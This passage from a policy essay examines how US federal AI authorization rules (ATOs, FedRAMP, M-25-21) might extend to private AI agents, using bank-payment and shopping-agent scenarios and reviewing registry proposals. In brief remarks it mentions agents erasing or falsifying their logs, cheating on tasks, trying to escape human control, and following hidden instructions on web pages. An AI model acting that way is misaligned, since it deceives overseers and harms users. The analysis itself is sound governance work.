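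That leaves unwillingness to enforce, which is harder to document because it mostly consists of inaction. The clearest evidence comes from the IRS, where auditors found that managers of the unit responsible for the AI inventory "did not prioritize" better documentation, even though the unit acknowledged that it would probably improve decisions about risk. Under the Biden-era rules, agencies that needed more time had to ask for it, and FedScoop reported that OMB approved five short extensions for DHS. M-25-21 offers no extensions, so an agency that misses the deadline is noncompliant. OMB does not appear to have announced any consequence for DHS or Justice.

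A check's timing also affects how well it binds. An agency must get an ATO before a system starts, and the long waits suggest that officials do hold systems back. The April deadline applied to tools that were already running, so enforcing it meant taking them away from people who relied on them. Some agencies have promised to do that. In *NARA 2025 AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, Shakir (2025) writes that the National Archives will apply a "hard stop" to any AI system that does not comply. But the agency had no high-impact uses when it made the promise, so it had not yet had to give up any tools under the policy.

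Missing entries in an inventory don't show whether an agency skipped the safeguards or only failed to publish a record of them. OMB could find out by asking the Justice Department for the impact assessments of the FBI's nine tools. If the FBI cannot produce them and has no waiver, M-25-21 already requires it to stop using the tools.

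## Whether these rules could govern agents outside government

Federal rules could reach private AI agents in two ways. Agencies buy so much software that vendors may build what the government asks for into the products they sell to everyone, which is a claim about the market that evidence can test. A legislature, an insurer or a large customer could also make private companies follow the same steps as an agency, with a named official, a defined system and a permission that someone can withdraw. This second route is a proposal, and it could be a good one even if federal purchasing had never changed a product.

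### How far federal purchasing reaches

The Defense Department buys more technology than any other agency, and its contract requirements can become de facto rules for non-military systems, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026). *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues more generally that suppliers adapt to procurement standards because government contracts are lucrative. It compares this to the US notification process for new medical devices. The comparison is loose, because a device maker must notify the regulator whoever the customer is, while a software company can decline to sell to the government.

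Some of the better evidence comes from a 2014 study of California cities that required new municipal buildings to meet a green building standard. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel found that these policies led private developers to adopt the standard more often and local suppliers to invest in the expertise to meet it. FedRAMP certifications could spread similarly, since they are public and a hospital can ask for a certified service.

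But the hospital would get only what the vendor can build or document. A vendor that has built a log of an agent's actions for the Agriculture Department can offer it to other customers at little cost. An appeals process or a test on real claims has to come from the deploying agency, so the vendor can't ship it with the product. Vendors can also keep government features in a separate government version. The most common federal route for buying AI treats it as ordinary commercial software, on commercial terms, as Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains. This leaves agencies less room to ask for changes.

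State governments have copied the certification part of the federal design. StateRAMP, a nonprofit program that began in 2021 and became GovRAMP in 2025, reviews cloud services for state and local governments against NIST controls. Texas created its own program by statute in 2021 and accepts certifications from both FedRAMP and StateRAMP, so one assessment can win a vendor more customers. Neither program appears to have published a comparison of breaches at certified and uncertified vendors, so their growth mainly suggests that governments find the model convenient.

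The Defense Department has gone further by applying security rules to its contractors' own networks. For years it let contractors attest to their own compliance with NIST's rules for protecting sensitive information. In 2019, its inspector general found that audited contractors did not implement those rules consistently. The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which it began writing into contracts in November 2025 and which will require many contractors to pass an outside assessment. If a contractor's internal agent handles sensitive defense information, the assessment should cover the system it runs on. This is probably the closest thing to a federal security authorization for privately run agents, though, like FedRAMP, it covers security and not whether an agent acts correctly.

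It is too early to know whether the certification reduces breaches, but the department has estimated its cost. The outside assessment and related paperwork would cost a small company about $105,000 every three years and a larger one about $118,000, not counting the security controls themselves. Averaged over the three years, that is about 3.5% of annual defense sales for a small company with $1 million in such sales and about 0.04% for a larger one with $100 million.

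FedRAMP has less information about its costs. It did not propose until January 2026, about fourteen years after the program began, that vendors report what they pay for independent assessments. It made that proposal to comply with the 2022 act. It also proposed a temporary route to certification for vendors that had unexpectedly lost their agency sponsors in 2025. Under the older process, one agency's change of plans could shut a vendor out of the whole federal market.

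### The argument for authorizing private agents

The case for extending the federal design to private companies has five premises:

1. Agents need permission before they act.
2. A named person should accept the risk.
3. The permission should rest on current evidence.
4. Someone should be able to revoke it.
5. Other organizations should be able to reuse the assessment.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) argues that every other safety-critical technology needs certification before deployment. Without it, regulators can only react to harm and insurers cannot price the risk. The paper proposes a machine-readable score for one AI system in one deployment, which is close to how an authorization to operate (ATO) works.

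The comparison with other technologies is weaker for agents, because most of what they do is trivial and delays can also cause harm. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because software fixes were waiting for an ATO. The premise is more plausible if it covers only actions that are dangerous or hard to reverse. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests something like occupational licensing for agents in fields such as law, finance and critical infrastructure.

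A court needs a named defendant and an address for serving legal papers. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that someone who signs a contract with an agent may have neither if nobody can identify the user who sent the agent out several days earlier. Company registration solved this problem for corporations.

Identifying a responsible person does not give that person control over the agent. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. Desai (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that modern software engineering can constrain an AI agent in ways arguably stronger than the law's constraints on a human agent. In a client-server design, for example, the server controls which of the agent's requests are carried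 out. The two positions are compatible. A signature gives an injured person someone to sue, and a well-designed server prevents some injuries, but neither is a substitute for the other.

An assessment becomes outdated when a vendor replaces the model. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose that AI companies publish "model deployment cards", perhaps every quarter, on how their released models behave. The cards could cover successful attempts to bypass safeguards, cheating on tasks and attempts to escape human control, and the companies already have most of the data.

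They would also be reporting on themselves, and an average across millions of users is weak evidence about one company's agent. Testing is also immature. Hadfield notes that governments have been unable to say how to run adversarial tests on AI or what result is acceptable. A more basic problem is that agents might tamper with logs. *An Economy of AI Agents* warns that they might erase or falsify their records if the record-keeping is weak. Any log that supports a permission should therefore be kept where the agent cannot write to it.

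Employers face penalties if they hire people without checking their right to work in the country. Hadfield's proposal would likewise require companies that deal with an agent to check its registration. If the registry suspended the agent, companies would stop dealing with it, even if nobody could access the computer it ran on.

Revoking an agent's permission works only if most companies check whether the permission is still valid. Revocation can also hurt people who depend on the agent. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, cites a Washington Post report that military commanders relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude, and that if the company had told them to stop, the administration would have used government powers to keep the model until it had a replacement. A hospital or a bank could become equally dependent. Whoever grants a revocable permission should ask who will do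 the agent's work if the permission is revoked.

Private companies already share security audits, as agencies share FedRAMP certifications, to avoid repeating work. But Carroll found that reuse of authorizations to operate (ATOs) had fallen short of its purpose even within the military, where everyone follows the same framework. She also reports that program managers and vendors often mistake another program's ATO for blanket approval. Companies can reuse evidence about how a vendor protects its servers, but they, like agencies, would have to test the agent's work themselves.

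### A bank's payment agent

Suppose a bank runs an agent that reads and pays invoices sent to its business customers. The authorizing official could be the bank's chief risk officer. The authorization boundary could include the agent, its credentials, its logs and its connection to the bank's ledger, but exclude the customers' accounting software and the payment network. Bank supervisors can already examine the bank's records and order it to stop an unsafe practice, so the agent's permission to operate would be revocable in practice.

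A private version of the ATO would probably be faster and more lenient than the federal one. A federal authorizing official loses little by delaying, but the bank would lose revenue every month it waited, and other people would bear part of the risk.

The risk officer can at least work out how much money the agent could send to the wrong place. If it can make 2,000 payments an hour of up to $5,000 each, and staff need ten minutes to stop it, it could send about 333 payments worth up to $1.67 million. The bank could lower the limits or hold capital against that sum. If stopping the agent actually took two hours because it ran at night, the total could reach $20 million.

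Third parties are harder to protect. If the agent follows a forged notice that a supplier has changed its bank account, the real supplier goes unpaid and may miss its own payroll. The supplier has no contract with the bank and never agreed to the use of the agent. A federal authorizing official also accepts risks on behalf of strangers, but under a duty imposed by public law. A bank executive who "accepts" a risk to the supplier's payroll is imposing that risk on the supplier without such a duty. The executive's signature would mean more if the law made the bank compensate the supplier.

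### A consumer's shopping agent

When a parent asks an agent on their phone to find a child's winter coat for under $60, no one has both the knowledge and the authority of an authorizing official. The parent gives the permission but can't evaluate the model, the developer can evaluate it but doesn't know what each household will ask for, and the card issuer sees only the payment. The authorization boundary also helps little, because the agent may visit twenty shops to find one coat, and any of their pages could contain hidden instructions.

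The developer and the parent would have to split the roles. An executive at the developer could answer for the product's security and default limits, while the parent sets a maximum for each purchase and each month. Lawmakers or courts would still have to decide who pays for mistakes. US rules on debit cards limit a consumer's losses from unauthorized transfers, but a transfer does not normally count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the card to the person who made it. The law appears unsettled on whether an AI agent counts as such a person. A parent whose agent bought 40 coats by mistake might therefore have less protection than one whose card was stolen.

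Some of the harm would come from many agents doing the same reasonable thing. If 10,000 copies of an agent each order a spare bottle of children's medicine when stocks run low, the shelves empty, though no parent did anything wrong or accepted that risk. Authorizing each deployment separately would not reveal this problem. Only the developer, or perhaps a large retailer, could see the pattern and limit it.

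Hadfield and colleagues propose identification that gets stricter as the stakes rise, which would avoid the absurdity of requiring official permission every time an agent buys a coat. An agent would carry an identifier that a third-party registry could link to a responsible person, as a license plate links a car to its owner. A shop could ignore the identifier, while a bank could ask for proof of what the agent may do. They cite a 2025 survey in which 42% of consumers said they would let AI shop entirely on their behalf in at least one product category, so the number of such agents could become very large.

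### Proposals for registering agents

The most detailed official proposal comes from Delaware, where many US companies are incorporated. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" whose daily affairs an AI agent would manage. The company could own property, make commitments and be sued in its own name. A committee of state officials, outside lawyers and technologists would decide which companies to admit to a 30-month trial. Each company would have to hold enough capital, log its activities and notify counterparties that it is an authorized test entity that the state does not endorse. Officials could suspend a company, revoke its authorization or ask a court to dissolve it.

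This has most of the parts of an ATO, but the person behind the company carries less of the risk. The company's single member must keep it adequately capitalized and is otherwise liable for its debts only in cases of fraud or willful violation of law. If officials had considered $50,000 adequate, and a company with that much in assets caused $400,000 of damage, the victims could be left with $350,000 in losses. The trial also excludes banking, so the payment agent could not use it.

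The proposal's independence is open to question. Nay runs Norm Ai, which is leading the work with industry. Patibanda-Sanchez, as Delaware's secretary of state, would sit on the admission committee with the chief justice of the state supreme court, which hears appeals from the court that would dissolve these companies.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a similar entity, the "A-corp", for a different reason. An agent may run as many copies or hand its work to models from several companies, so it is unclear which of them the law should hold responsible. Under the proposal, courts would take compensation from the A-corp's property, and its AI managers would decide which copies and models to trust. Managers that chose badly would lose the money they needed to keep running. This avoids the need to count agents, but it assumes that the managers would respond sensibly to the prospect of losing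 resources, and it does not compensate victims for losses beyond the A-corp's assets.

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) prefers voluntary registration at three levels, with a surety bond at the highest. The register would give insurers information they need to sell coverage, and legal protections would encourage people to join.

| Proposal | What the register would contain | Who or what would pay for harm | How people would come to use it |
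|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield | The agent | A person or company, or the agent itself if the law allows | Legal requirement that counterparties check |
| Hadfield and colleagues | An identifier linked to a responsible person | That person | Industry adoption at first |
| Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez | A company that an agent manages | The company, and its member in limited cases | Application to a state trial |
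| *How to Count AIs* | An AI-run company | The company's property | Legal requirement that businesses check |
| Werbach | The agent, at one of three levels | A surety bond at the highest level | Voluntary registration |

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) criticizes the EU's register of high-risk AI because a register helps people find someone to sue but does not stop an agent. It adds that the register probably misses most AI agents. The paper proposes instead that each party's software check an agent's governed actions against its legal authority before the agent acts. This is similar to the tokens the benefits agency uses to limit its agent to one claim. The check would catch a payment above the limit, but a forged invoice for an ordinary amount could still pass.

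### Canada's graded safeguards

Canada's federal government has graded its automated systems by their effect on people since 2019. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the assistant deputy minister responsible for a program, or another named official, must complete and publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before a system goes into production. The assessment places the system at one of four levels, ranging from minor, easily reversed effects to severe, permanent ones. Systems at the two lower levels may make decisions by themselves, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. An early draft of the government's guidance, *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, also required systems at the highest level to have specific authority from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee.

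The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision at any point, even if an officer makes the final choice. This avoids the American argument over what counts as a "principal basis" for a decision, and it is essentially the test Sorelle Friedler said would be easier to apply. It would cover the agent summary that left out page 14 of a claimant's file, without anyone having to prove how much the summary influenced the caseworker.

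Canadian departments must also tell people in advance that an automated system will make all or part of a decision, and afterwards give them a meaningful explanation of how and why it was made. The Biden administration's memorandum required US agencies to notify the public, but Langevin notes that M-25-21 replaced this duty with discretionary language on public engagement. Canadian officials must update the assessment whenever a system's functionality or scope changes, whereas the test in M-25-21 is whether a change alters the AI's impact.

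If Canada ran the benefits agent, the agent's impact level under the directive would depend on how easily the department could correct a wrongly closed claim. The agent might be allowed to decide alone if the department could reopen claims within days. If people could lose their homes because of a closure, a caseworker would have to make the final decision, but might still approve it without reviewing the case carefully. The directive applies only to decisions about the government's clients, so it would not cover the agent's order for 4,000 scanners.

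The directive does not bind private companies, but grading an agent's actions by how easily they can be undone would suit them. A parent can return a coat, so a shopping agent could buy one unsupervised. A bank usually cannot recall a wire transfer once the recipient has withdrawn the money, so it could require an employee to approve transfers above a certain size, or it could hold them for an hour.

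### Whether early access to models is licensing

In 2026, a separate debate began over whether the federal government was licensing AI models before their release. Purchasing rules apply because the government is a customer, but this debate is about models that companies sell to anyone. It also concerns the models themselves rather than what agents built on them may do.

An executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary framework for the most capable models and disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which returned on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6's first release to a small group of partners. It released the model broadly after the administration reportedly approved it in July.

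Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one. It says companies that saw what happened to Anthropic can hardly regard later requests as voluntary. The complaint is not limited to the president's opponents on the left, since Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also called the order a de facto preapproval regime. Within two days of the order, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) had noted that the order ruled out licensing while building much of the framework for a mandatory system.

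A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The order's text supports that position, and OpenAI agreed to the limits. But the same story reported that the administration had begun to dictate which organizations could use the newest models.

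"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of the effect, because a company that waits for the government's approval behaves much like one that needs a license. But the label is too generous in one respect, because a company that applies for an ordinary license can usually read the criteria and challenge a refusal. The administration reportedly finished this framework in early August and did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether companies could share models with foreign governments.

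The secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the large companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. As a compromise, Tech Policy Press suggests that the government publish the thresholds that trigger a review but keep the tests classified. The government already uses public measures such as processor speed to decide which computer chips need an export license.

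A review of this kind would be a poor substitute for authorizing an agent. A model that poses no unusual cybersecurity risk can still misread payslips or pay forged invoices, and the reviewers would not know which company planned to use it for such work.

### Paperwork, incumbents and political pressure

The federal experience suggests that private companies adopting these rules might complete the paperwork without becoming safer. Carroll calls the ATO process "compliance theater" because assessors rarely understand the newest software, the threats to it, the mission and the framework all at once. Private assessors would face the same shortage of expertise, and probably a worse conflict of interest if the companies they assessed paid them.

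She proposes changing what counts as evidence. She suggests continuous attack testing, automatically removing systems whose owners leave known vulnerabilities unfixed, and giving contractors and program managers security report cards that stay on their professional records. A bank could do something similar by sending its payment agent forged invoices every week and reporting the results to its supervisor. Those results would be harder to fake than a plan, though the supervisor would still have to act on bad ones.

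Large suppliers would have an advantage under almost any version of these rules. The defense certification costs about the same whatever a company's size, and capital requirements like Delaware's favor companies that already have capital. Reusable assessments and exemptions for low-risk agents would reduce this advantage. Hadfield, working with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, has proposed another answer, which is to have private regulators compete. The government would set outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license firms to work out what AI companies must do to meet them. Competition might make compliance cheaper, but companies could also shop for the most lenient regulator, as some federal program managers shop for an authorizing official. Hadfield relies on government oversight of the licensed firms to prevent that.

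A government that could authorize private agents could also use that power to punish companies it disliked, and the Anthropic dispute shows that this risk is real. The Center for American Progress imagines one party's national committee getting early access to a new model before an election while the other party's committee gets none. It accepts that a president may need temporary power to restrict a dangerous model, but wants mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. The same protections would suit an agent registry, since revoking a registration could close a business overnight.

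Companies and their critics both object to making such rules without legislation. FedScoop reported that at a July 2026 listening session on GSA's AI clause, a Palantir representative complained that no statute required the clause and that it rewrote commercial license terms. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the June order as part of a broader preference for executive discretion over ordinary rulemaking. Tillipman calls the trend "regulation by contract". In her view, contracts lack the public deliberation and durability of statutes, and suppliers usually get remedies months or years after the disputed use.

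The administration could answer that Congress has moved more slowly than the technology. Contracts and executive orders can at least change within weeks. Insurers and large customers can also act quickly, by refusing to cover or buy an agent whose permissions nobody has tested.

But neither contracts nor insurance policies reliably protect outsiders. An insurer wants to avoid the losses it covers, and a customer bargains for itself. Private registries have the same limit, as Hadfield notes, because they can manage relations only among their members and the parties to a transaction. The supplier who went unpaid because of a forged notice had not signed any of these agreements. A legislature or a court would have to change the law to give that supplier a claim against the bank, or to make strangers check an agent's registration before dealing with it.
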